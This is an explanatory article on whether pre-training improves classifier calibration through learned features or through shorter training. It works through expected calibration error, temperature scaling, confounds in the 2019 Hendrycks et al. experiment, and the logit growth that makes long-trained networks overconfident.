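# Why pre-training improves the calibration of classifiers: learned features or shorter, easier training

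## What do calibration, pre-training and convergence mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "lorry", or a news article to "sport" or "finance". Most classifiers are now neural networks, which output a probability for every class along with their choice. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the network is right. If a well-calibrated network labels 100 photographs with a probability of 0.8 each, about 80 of the labels are correct. Calibration matters when people act on the probabilities. For example, a hospital that passes low-confidence scans to a doctor needs the network to assign low confidence to the scans it gets wrong.

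Pre-training means training a network on one dataset, usually a large one, before training it on the task of interest. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) reported that pre-trained image classifiers were better calibrated than classifiers trained from random weights. The representation explanation is that the features learned in pre-training improve calibration even when training length and fit to the training data are equal. The optimisation explanation is that the pre-trained network just reaches good accuracy sooner and stops training before it becomes overconfident. Telling these explanations apart requires fairly exact definitions, starting with confidence.

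### From raw scores to confidence

For each input a network computes a list of raw scores, one per class, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the first class, and its confidence is the probability of that class, 0.84. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. Doubling them to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.98. A network can therefore become much more confident without changing any of its predictions, and long training tends to have this effect.

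### Calibrated for every class, or for the top class

The strict definition of calibration covers all classes. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state it roughly as follows. Take all the inputs for which the network outputs the same list of probabilities $p$. The share of them that belongs to class $y$ must equal $p_y$, for every class and every list. They then work with a weaker condition, top-label calibration, which concerns the predicted class alone:

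$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three classes for each of 100 inputs, of which 60 belong to the first class, 10 to the second and 30 to the third. On these inputs the network has top-label calibration, because its confidence of 0.6 matches the fraction that belong to the first class. It does not have calibration for all classes, because its probabilities for the second and third are swapped.

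Researchers mostly settle for the weaker condition because the strict one takes too much data to check. Checking the strict condition requires grouping similar lists of probabilities, and *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating calibration error, points out that dividing up the space of possible lists scales poorly with the number of classes. Top-label confidence is a single number between 0 and 1, so it is far easier to divide into intervals.

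A network is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. The same network can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

### Expected calibration error

A network seldom outputs exactly the same confidence twice, so nobody can read its accuracy at a confidence of, say, 0.8137 from a finite test set. The usual way round this is to sort the test predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare mean confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, take the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. This is the expected calibration error (ECE):

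$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of test predictions, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$. The root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

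Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into two bins. In the first, 600 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90. In the second, 400 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The root-mean-square error is √(0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.01), or about 0.074. It is higher because squaring gives the larger gap more weight, and with the same bins it is never lower than the ECE.

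The two measures are also often computed with different bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) puts about 100 predictions in each bin because confidences are spread unevenly along the scale, and the 2019 pre-training experiment does the same. An error of 3 per cent may therefore not mean the same degree of miscalibration in two different papers.

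The choice of bins matters because wide bins hide errors. If the second group in the example were right 80 per cent of the time, it would be underconfident by 0.10, and the ECE with two bins would still be 0.07. Merging the bins would give a mean confidence of 0.85 against an accuracy of 0.86, and so an ECE of 0.01 for the same network. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports such underestimates of calibration error in real experiments with the customary 15 bins.

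Narrow bins, by contrast, can overstate the calibration error because each holds few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 13 predictions in a bin, all at a confidence of 0.8, the accuracy in that bin will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.11. With 1,000 predictions, the standard deviation drops to about 0.013. The formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations above and below the confidence both add to the error instead of cancelling out.

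Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They built a perfectly calibrated artificial model with confidences like those of a real image classifier, and drew a million samples of 200 predictions from it. Its true calibration error was zero, but the binned estimate with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large. Bins with equal numbers of predictions did better than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the size of the test set. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the number of test examples. The bound on the bias then shrinks only with the inverse cube root, so halving the bound takes eight times as much test data.

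Roelofs and colleagues also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. The binned estimate will therefore tend to overstate the calibration error of a well-calibrated network more than that of a badly calibrated one, making the difference between them look smaller than it is. Two well-calibrated networks may be impossible to rank on a small test set.

### Accurate but badly calibrated, and the reverse

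Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to lower a loss. For classifiers the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The Brier score, also common, is the squared distance between the list of predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Both are proper losses, meaning no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities.

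Every proper loss splits into two parts. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, write $f(X)$ for the network's output and $C$ for the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive that output. Then:

$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(f(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The first part measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the actual frequencies. For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance, and for cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second part, refinement error, is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the output is known. It is zero if the output determines the class, and highest if the output carries no information about the class. Equivalently, it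 is the loss that would remain if every stated probability were corrected to the true frequency.

The split is easy to calculate when the only question is whether the top prediction is right. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on data augmentation, notes that the Brier score is then the square of the root-mean-square calibration error plus the average of $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy at each level of confidence. In the original example, if every prediction has exactly the mean confidence of its group, the calibration part is 0.0055 and the refinement part is 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.15. Refinement therefore makes up about 96 per cent of the loss, even though the network is overconfident by seven points.

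A network can be well calibrated but inaccurate. If it gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1, whatever the input, it is perfectly calibrated but right only one time in ten. A network that is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99 is much more accurate, but has an ECE of 0.09. A low ECE is therefore no evidence of good features, and a comparison of two networks has to include accuracy as well as calibration.

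A network trained on a proper loss can still be miscalibrated. Minderer and colleagues explain that a proper loss guarantees calibration only at its minimum and with unlimited data. With finite data, a network can lower its training loss in ways that do not carry over to new inputs.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can often reduce overconfidence with little computation. It divides all logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The practitioner fits $T$ after training by minimising cross-entropy on held-out labelled data, while the network's weights stay fixed. Dividing by a positive number does not change the order of the logits, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same.

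Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, and measured an ECE of 16.53 per cent. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced it to 1.26 per cent. They also tried matrix scaling, which passes the logits through a full linear transformation. With 100 classes, they had to fit 10,100 parameters on 5,000 held-out images, and the ECE rose to 25.49 per cent. Matrix scaling can also change the network's predictions. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method that never changes them.

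Temperature scaling corrects average overconfidence or underconfidence. It moves confidence in the same direction for every input, so if a network is overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.70, any temperature that improves one group makes the other worse. It also leaves refinement error unchanged, because the scaling can be undone exactly, so the rescaled probabilities carry the same information. It is not guaranteed to work under distribution shift, where the test data differ from the data used to fit $T$.

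Mattei and Loureiro describe one case in which temperature scaling can make calibration worse. If the network makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the fitted network assigns a probability near 1 to its top class for every input. This is correct if the task has no uncertainty, but more often the held-out set was too small and the scaling has added overconfidence. Forbidding temperatures below 1 is a simple safeguard.

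Minderer and colleagues report calibration before and after temperature scaling, because a difference in average confidence can mask other differences between networks. If a gap in ECE between two networks disappears after temperature scaling, the networks differed mainly in the scale of their logits.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and training from scratch

Every layer of a network except the last computes features of the input. In an image network, the early layers typically detect edges and textures, and later ones respond to larger patterns. The final set of features is the network's representation of the input, which the last layer weights to produce the logits.

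Image classifiers are often pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The practitioner then replaces the last layer with a new one that fits the classes of the target task. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) describe two ways to continue from there. One is to freeze the pre-trained weights and train only the new last layer on the target data, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. The other, full fine-tuning, continues to train all the weights, so the features can change too. For comparison, they also trained the same architectures from scratch, starting from random weights and using only the target data.

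### Convergence and the two ways to count training

In each training update, the network processes a small batch of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. A network converges as its training loss or its accuracy approaches a stable level, and faster convergence means reaching that level in fewer updates. Accuracy can level off while the loss is still falling, so it helps to specify which measure is meant.

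A pass over the data, or epoch, uses every training example once. The number of updates equals the number of passes times the number of training examples, divided by the batch size. The same number of updates can therefore mean very different numbers of passes on datasets of different sizes. Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned every network for 20,000 updates with batches of 256 images, which is about 68 passes over their largest dataset (75,750 training images) and about 2,500 over their smallest (2,040 images).

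Pre-training increases the total number of images a network processes but reduces the number of passes it makes over the target data. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) gives both counts for object detection on COCO, a dataset of roughly 118,000 photographs. The pre-trained network makes 100 passes over ImageNet and then about 24 over COCO. The network trained from scratch makes about 72 passes over COCO, three times as many, and none over ImageNet. In total, the pre-trained network processes some 131 million images and the other about 8.5 million. But COCO images are much larger, so the two networks process nearly the same number of pixels, around 9 trillion each.

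The second count is more informative about calibration on the target task, because only repeated exposure to the target examples makes a network increasingly confident in their labels. The 2019 experiment was similarly uneven, with 10 or 20 passes over the target data after pre-training and 100 when training from scratch.

The number of passes does not determine the amount of training either, because the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Ten passes at a learning rate of 0.001 may leave the weights close to their starting values, while ten at 0.1 can move them far from those values.

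## Which experiment raised the question, and what did it leave undecided?

The 2019 experiment was a reply to He, Girshick and Dollár, who had found that object detectors trained from scratch catch up with pre-trained ones if they train long enough, and concluded that pre-training mostly speeds up convergence. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika accepted this for accuracy but argued that pre-training improves other properties of a network. They tested calibration, the ability to recognise images that belong to none of the classes, and resistance to wrong training labels, unequal class sizes and adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool the network).

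### The calibration experiment

All the calibration tests used a Wide ResNet 40-2, an image network with 40 layers, each twice as wide as in the standard design. Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained it for 100 passes over Downsampled ImageNet, which has ImageNet's 1,000 classes at only 32 × 32 pixels. They then fine-tuned all the weights on one of three target datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, also 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Tiny ImageNet has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels. For this dataset, they pre-trained at 64 × 64 pixels and left the 200 classes out of the pre-training data. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from scratch on each target dataset.

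The calibration errors, in per cent, were as follows:

| Measure | Target dataset | From scratch | Pre-trained | From scratch ÷ pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Root-mean-square error | CIFAR-100 | 13.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Root-mean-square error | Tiny ImageNet | 8.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Mean absolute error | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Mean absolute error | CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
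| Mean absolute error | Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The mean absolute error is the ECE computed with bins of 100 predictions. Both errors fell by at least half on every dataset, and on CIFAR-100 the mean absolute error fell to about a quarter of its original value.

The true improvement may be larger than the measured one, because bins of 100 predictions add considerable chance error. At a confidence of $c$, the chance variance of the accuracy in such a bin is $c(1-c)/100$, so a perfectly calibrated network with a confidence of 0.9 on every image would have a measured root-mean-square error of √(0.09/100), or 3 per cent. If its confidences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error would be about 4.1 per cent. The pre-trained networks' errors on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are close to these values, so those networks may have been almost perfectly calibrated. Chance error of this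 size is too small to explain the 13.3 per cent error of the network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100.

Pre-training may also have worked well on CIFAR because ImageNet contains many similar classes. Hendrycks and colleagues counted 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, many of them dog breeds. In the test with unequal class sizes, removing these classes from pre-training raised the error rate by only 2.1 points, while pre-training's lead over the best alternative method was 12.6 points. They do not report how removing the classes affected calibration. On Tiny ImageNet, however, pre-training halved the calibration error even though the pre-training and target data had no classes in common, so class overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

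They also checked whether the networks are less confident on images that belong to none of their classes, such as the photographs of places in Places365. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a lower confidence than a familiar one. With Places365 as the unfamiliar images, pre-training raised the AUROC from 87.4 to 91.0 per cent for CIFAR-10 and from 74.1 to 74.6 for CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 76.8 to 74.6 for Tiny ImageNet. The average for CIFAR-100 over eight kinds of unfamiliar image rose much more, from 69.4 to 83.1 per cent, but most of that gain came from two kinds of random noise. Over the other six, the average rose from 75.7 to 78.3.

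The AUROC depends on the order of the confidences, not on whether they match the accuracy. On CIFAR-100, pre-training greatly improved calibration but barely changed how well confidence separated familiar images from photographs of places. Reducing the overall scale of the logits could produce a similar pattern, and long training tends to increase that scale. This is only weak evidence for the optimisation explanation, because the test does not measure how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions on familiar images.

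Temperature scaling could have tested the point more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues held back 10 per cent of the training data to fit a temperature, which lowered the pre-trained network's root-mean-square error on Tiny ImageNet from 4.15 to 3.55 per cent. They conclude that pre-training and temperature scaling complement each other. They do not report the scratch network's error after temperature scaling, which would be more useful. If that error had also fallen to about 3.5 per cent, the two networks would have differed mainly in the scale of their logits, and fitting a temperature would have improved calibration as much as pre-training did.

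Xingchen Liu and Rongyu Wang repeated the tests in December 2019 for a class reproduction of the paper. Their calibration errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 match the published ones to every printed digit. Results from separately trained networks rarely match so closely, so this was probably not an independent replication. They also kept the original training schedules, including all the differences between the two groups.

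### What differed besides the starting weights

The pre-trained and scratch networks differed in nearly every training setting that could affect calibration:

| | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | After 100 passes over Downsampled ImageNet |
| Passes over the target data | 100 | 10 (20 on Tiny ImageNet) |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Dropout rate | 0.3 | None |
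| Learning rate × passes | 10 | 0.01 (0.02 on Tiny ImageNet) |

The learning rate of 0.1 for the networks trained from scratch comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' other tests. They do not repeat it when they describe the calibration tests, but they note that most settings carry over.

On CIFAR, the fine-tuned networks made a tenth as many passes over the training data as the networks trained from scratch, at a hundredth of the learning rate. The product of passes and learning rate was therefore 1,000 times smaller for the fine-tuned networks; on Tiny ImageNet it was 500 times smaller. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) describe the number of updates times the learning rate, in a simple case, as the reciprocal of a regularisation parameter, which is the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights from moving far.

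The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single weight $w$ that starts at zero. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(w - w^*)^2$, where $w^*$ is the best value and $\lambda$ sets how steeply the loss rises away from it. After $\tau$ updates at a learning rate of $\eta$, gradient descent has moved the weight to

$$w_\tau = \bigl[1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^\tau\bigr]\,w^* \approx \eta\tau\lambda\, w^* \quad \text{while } \eta\tau\lambda \text{ is small.}$$

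Now suppose that training runs to the end, but with a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha w^2$ added to the loss. The weight then settles at

$$w = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha}\,w^* \approx \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,w^* \quad \text{when } \alpha \text{ is large.}$$

The two results agree if $\alpha = 1/(\eta\tau)$. Cutting $\eta\tau$ 1,000-fold therefore has the same effect as making the penalty for moving away from the starting weights 1,000 times as strong. In a fine-tuned network, those starting weights are the pre-trained ones. A short training run with a low learning rate therefore both limits overconfidence and preserves the pre-trained features, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

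In a real network the ratio is only a crude measure of how much more one network trained than another. The approximation holds only while the weights are far from their best values, because further updates hardly matter once a weight has reached its best value. The size of an update also depends on the gradient, not just the learning rate. A network that already fits nearly all its training examples has small gradients, so its ninetieth pass changes the weights less than its second, even though both count equally in the product.

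Wide ResNets rescale the signals at each layer, so multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten leaves the output practically unchanged but reduces the effect of an update of a given size. The same learning rate can therefore produce faster or slower learning depending on the size of the starting weights. A better measure would be how closely each network fitted its training labels at the end, but Hendrycks and colleagues give no training losses for these networks.

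The scratch networks were also the only ones trained with dropout, which switched off a random 30 per cent of their units at each update to make them less likely to memorise the training examples. If dropout reduces overconfidence, as one would expect of a method against overfitting, the gap would have been even larger without it. The experiment included no scratch networks without dropout, so the size and even the direction of this effect are uncertain.

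### The missing accuracies

The two groups may also have differed in accuracy, which affects calibration directly. Suppose two networks each have an average confidence of 0.85, but one is right 75 per cent of the time and the other 82 per cent. The less accurate network's ECE is at least 0.10, while the other's could be as low as 0.03. The second network is better calibrated only because it makes fewer mistakes.

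Hendrycks and colleagues report calibration errors but not the accuracies of the same networks. Those accuracies are not in the appendix or the code repository's README either. The closest substitutes come from other tests, and their results conflict.

Pre-training greatly improved accuracy in the test with unequal class sizes, which used the same architecture. Even with the mildest imbalance, it cut the error rate from 15.8 to 7.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0 to 33.5 per cent on CIFAR-100. But some classes in this test had few training images, which is where pre-training helps most, and fine-tuning lasted 50 passes through the training data instead of 10.

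In the test with adversarial images, pre-training barely changed accuracy on unaltered images, which went from 87.3 to 87.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 59.1 to 59.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. But these networks were much wider than the calibration networks and were trained on adversarial images throughout, so pre-training could have changed the calibration networks' accuracy by several points or hardly at all. A change of several points would matter on CIFAR-100, where pre-training reduced the mean absolute error by 7.8 points.

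### Five explanations for the gap

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give two explanations. They present a graph in which a classifier becomes more overconfident as training goes on, and add that pre-training allows fast convergence and so can avoid the problem. In their conclusion, they instead credit the pre-trained representations and claim that the benefits go beyond quick convergence. The experiment is consistent with both accounts, and with others that follow from the differences in training:

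- Better features (the representation explanation). Pre-trained features may, for instance, distinguish clear images from ambiguous ones, so that the last layer can assign lower confidence to the ambiguous ones.
- Fewer passes over the target data (the optimisation explanation). Ten or 20 passes may be enough for good accuracy but too few for much overconfidence to develop.
- A better-scaled start. Pre-training leaves the weights at sizes from which training runs smoothly. The learned features do not matter, so random weights of the same sizes would do equally well.
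- Higher accuracy or a smaller generalisation gap. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly becomes confident on them, and much of this confidence carries over to new images. If its average confidence on test images equals its training accuracy, its overconfidence is exactly the generalisation gap. Anything that narrows the gap then improves calibration by the same amount.
- Different regularisation. The lower learning rate or the absence of dropout changed calibration, and the starting weights had little to do with it.

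These explanations lead to different predictions for an experiment in which both networks make the same number of passes over the target data at the same learning rate:

| Explanation | Gap in calibration at equal training length and learning rate | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Better features | Remains | Remains when both networks also have the same training loss |
| Fewer passes | Closes | The fine-tuned network becomes more overconfident as training continues |
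| Better-scaled start | Closes if the scale only speeds up training, otherwise remains | Random weights of the same sizes give the same calibration as pre-trained weights |
| Higher accuracy or smaller generalisation gap | Remains as far as the networks still differ in accuracy | Networks with equal training and test accuracy are equally well calibrated |
| Different regularisation | Closes if the learning rate was responsible, remains if dropout was | Changing dropout alone changes the gap |

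More than one of the explanations can be true, because some describe stages of the same process. Good features may allow a network to reach high accuracy after ten passes, and stopping that early may keep it from becoming overconfident. The features would then improve calibration, but only by making short training possible. The representation explanation makes the stronger claim that the features improve calibration even when the networks being compared are trained for the same number of passes.

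Someone who fine-tunes a pre-trained classifier for 100 passes over the data at a high learning rate should expect to lose the calibration benefit if it comes only from stopping early, but to keep at least part of it if the learned features have an effect of their own.

Training both networks for the same number of passes does not settle the matter, because the one that converges faster will fit the training data more closely. Suppose that after 100 passes the pre-trained network has a training loss of 0.01 and the network trained from scratch has a loss of 0.05. The pre-trained network could then be more overconfident even if its features help calibration, because it has come closer to memorising the labels. One way to avoid this problem is to compare the networks at the same training loss, however many passes each needs. Erhan and colleagues made this comparison nine years before the calibration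 experiment, in a dispute about why pre-training reduces test error.

### The same dispute in 2010

At the time, researchers struggled to train networks with more than two or three layers from random weights. From 2006 on, they got around the problem with unsupervised pre-training, which needs no labels. Each layer in turn learns to represent the output of the layer below it, and then the whole network trains on the labelled task. Erhan and colleagues pre-trained the layers either as denoising auto-encoders, which learn to reconstruct an input from a corrupted copy, or as restricted Boltzmann machines, which are probabilistic models of the input. Their main dataset was MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Pre-training on MNIST used the same images as the labelled task, so the pre-trained networks had no extra images to learn from.

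Erhan and colleagues compared three hypotheses. Under the preconditioning hypothesis, pre-training only puts the weights into a suitable range. Under the optimisation hypothesis, it starts the network in a region from which gradient descent reaches a lower training loss. Under the regularisation hypothesis, it restricts the network to solutions that generalise better, even if their training loss is the same or higher. Their optimisation hypothesis concerns how low the training loss can go, whereas the optimisation explanation for calibration concerns how soon training can stop.

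The experiment tested preconditioning by drawing new weights at random from the distribution of the pre-trained weights in each layer. The new weights had the right sizes but none of the learned structure. Networks with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.77 per cent with ordinary random weights, 1.69 per cent with the redrawn weights and 1.37 per cent with the pre-trained weights. The redrawn weights recovered about a fifth of the benefit, and their difference from ordinary random weights was not significant. With one hidden layer, the redrawn weights did slightly worse than ordinary random weights, at 1.94 per cent against 1.81. These results count against a better-scaled start as an explanation for the gain in accuracy on MNIST. The experiment did not measure calibration, which depends more on the scale of the weights than accuracy does, so a better-scaled start could still explain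 the gain in calibration.

Erhan and colleagues compared 400 networks with pre-training and 400 without at each of three depths. After every pass over the data, they plotted the cross-entropy loss on the test set against the loss on the training set. At the same training loss, the pre-trained networks consistently had a lower test loss. With two or three hidden layers, they did not necessarily reach the lower training loss that the optimisation hypothesis would require. Their advantage was therefore in generalising to new images.

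This result has some bearing on calibration because cross-entropy is a proper loss, so it is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Since the pre-trained networks had a lower test loss, at least one of these errors must have been lower. The networks could have been less overconfident, better at separating the digits, or both, and the published curves do not show which. The comparison does show that pre-training can reduce a loss that includes calibration error even when the networks fit the training labels equally well.

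Early stopping had distorted the result of a 2007 test by Bengio and colleagues, which limited the top layer to 20 units so that it could not memorise the training set by itself. Pre-trained networks reached lower training and test errors, which supported the optimisation hypothesis, but training had stopped early, before the networks converged. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without early stopping, the pre-trained networks ended with a higher training error than the others but still had the lower test error. Erhan and colleagues suggested that early stopping had kept the networks without pre-training from getting close to their own minimum. The 2019 calibration experiment has a related weakness, since its two groups also stopped at different stages of fitting the target data.

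Two further results on MNIST favoured regularisation. Pre-training helped networks with large layers but harmed those with small ones, as one would expect if it adds a restriction, because small networks already have too little capacity. But ordinary penalties on the size of the weights gave much less benefit in test error than pre-training did.

The results were different on InfiniteMNIST, which provides a practically unlimited supply of training data by distorting the original digits. The pre-trained networks trained for 2.5 million updates without labels and 7.5 million with labels, while ordinary networks trained for 10 million with labels. An ordinary regulariser should matter less as data accumulate, because there is less overfitting to prevent. But the advantage of pre-training persisted, and the pre-trained networks also had a lower error on the examples they had trained on. Erhan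 and colleagues acknowledge that this fits the optimisation hypothesis.

They reconcile the two sets of results by arguing that early training has a lasting influence. As the weights grow, gradient descent becomes less able to leave the region it has entered, so what the network learns at the start limits what it can learn later. To test this, they replaced one million of the ten million training examples at a time and measured how much the network's final outputs changed. Replacing the earliest examples changed the outputs more than replacing those in the middle, and pre-trained networks were less sensitive to the replacements throughout. The very last examples also had a large influence, which they attribute to the constant learning rate.

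If this account is right, pre-trained features affect the final network partly by determining which solutions later training can reach, so the total benefit cannot be divided into one part due to the features and another due to the optimisation. An experiment can still measure how much of the calibration advantage remains at a given training length or training loss, but the answer may depend on the length or loss chosen.

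## Why does longer training make a classifier overconfident?

The optimisation explanation depends on a classifier becoming more overconfident the longer it trains. The main reason to expect this is that the cross-entropy loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training example correctly. Further training can then lower the loss just by enlarging the logits, which also raises the network's confidence on new inputs, including those it gets wrong.

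### Why larger logits keep lowering the loss

With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on the score $s$, the difference between the two logits. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the network predicts the class that matches the sign of $s$, with confidence $1/(1+e^{-|s|})$. The product $m = ys$ is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong, and the cross-entropy for the example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

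Now multiply every score by the same number $\alpha$. The average training loss and its slope are

$$L(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\bigl(1+e^{-\alpha m_i}\bigr), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\alpha} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{1+e^{\alpha m_i}}$$

If the network classifies every training example correctly, all the $m_i$ are positive, so the slope is negative for every $\alpha$. Increasing $\alpha$ then always lowers the loss, and no finite $\alpha$ minimizes it. The predicted classes stay the same, as they do under temperature scaling. With more than two classes, scaling up all the logits also lowers the loss if the true class has the highest logit for every training example.

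Training errors stop this growth. Suppose all scores have the same size $c$ and a fraction $q$ of the training predictions are wrong. The loss is then $(1-q)\ln(1+e^{-c}) + q\ln(1+e^{c})$, which is lowest when

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-c}} = 1-q$$

Minimising cross-entropy tends to match a network's confidence to its accuracy on the training data. With 10 per cent training errors the best confidence is 0.90, with 1 per cent it is 0.99, and with none it approaches 1. If accuracy on new data is lower, the network is overconfident there.

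Take a network that classifies all its training examples correctly and 90 per cent of its test examples, again with all scores of size $c$:

| Score size $c$ | Confidence | Test accuracy | ECE | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.90 | 0.169 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.90 | 0.093 | 0.007 | 0.507 |
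| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

The network is underconfident at a score size of 1, perfectly calibrated at ln 9, and increasingly overconfident beyond that. As $c$ grows, the ECE approaches the test error of 0.10. The test loss is lowest at ln 9, but the training loss keeps falling throughout the table, so there is no indication in the training data that the network has passed the right scale.

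Large logits harm calibration only because the network still makes mistakes on new data. If it classified every test example correctly, its ECE would be one minus its average confidence, and further growth in the logits would improve its calibration.

### How quickly the logits grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the speed of this growth for linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the input features. They assume that some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, that the learning rate is constant and fairly small, and that no penalty holds the weights down. After $t$ updates, the weights are

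$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights grow without limit, but only as the logarithm of the number of updates.

The score grows logarithmically with training because of the shape of the loss. For a correctly classified example with a large score $c$, the gradient is about $e^{-c}$, so each update adds less to the score than the one before. If $\tau$ is the amount of training, the score roughly follows $dc/d\tau = e^{-c}$, so $c$ is $\ln \tau$ plus a small correction. Every tenfold increase in training therefore adds about $\ln 10$, or 2.3, to the score.

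An increase of 2.3 can affect calibration a lot. Suppose the network in the table reaches a score size of 2.2 after ten passes over its data and its scores then grow at this rate. After 100 passes, its score size would be about 4.5, its confidence 0.989 and its ECE 0.089. The schedules of Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika on CIFAR also differed by a factor of ten, but the calculation only illustrates the size of the effect, because the law describes the late training of a linear model at a constant learning rate and their networks were deep.

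Under the same assumptions, the training loss falls about as fast as $1/t$, while the direction of the weights, which determines the predicted class, approaches its final value only as fast as $1/\ln t$. Accuracy can therefore still improve when the training loss is already tiny, and Soudry and colleagues point out that it may do so even while the loss on held-out data rises. The same additional training can thus improve accuracy and worsen calibration.

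The theorem also covers classification with several classes and, under restrictive conditions, the training of one layer of a deep network. It does not cover deep networks in which all the layers change at once, so experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary networks behave this way.

### Overconfidence in deep networks

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was much more overconfident on CIFAR-100 than a five-layer design from 1998. They reasoned that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by raising its confidence, and that larger networks can raise it more. In their CIFAR-100 tests, ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, even where the added capacity reduced the classification error.

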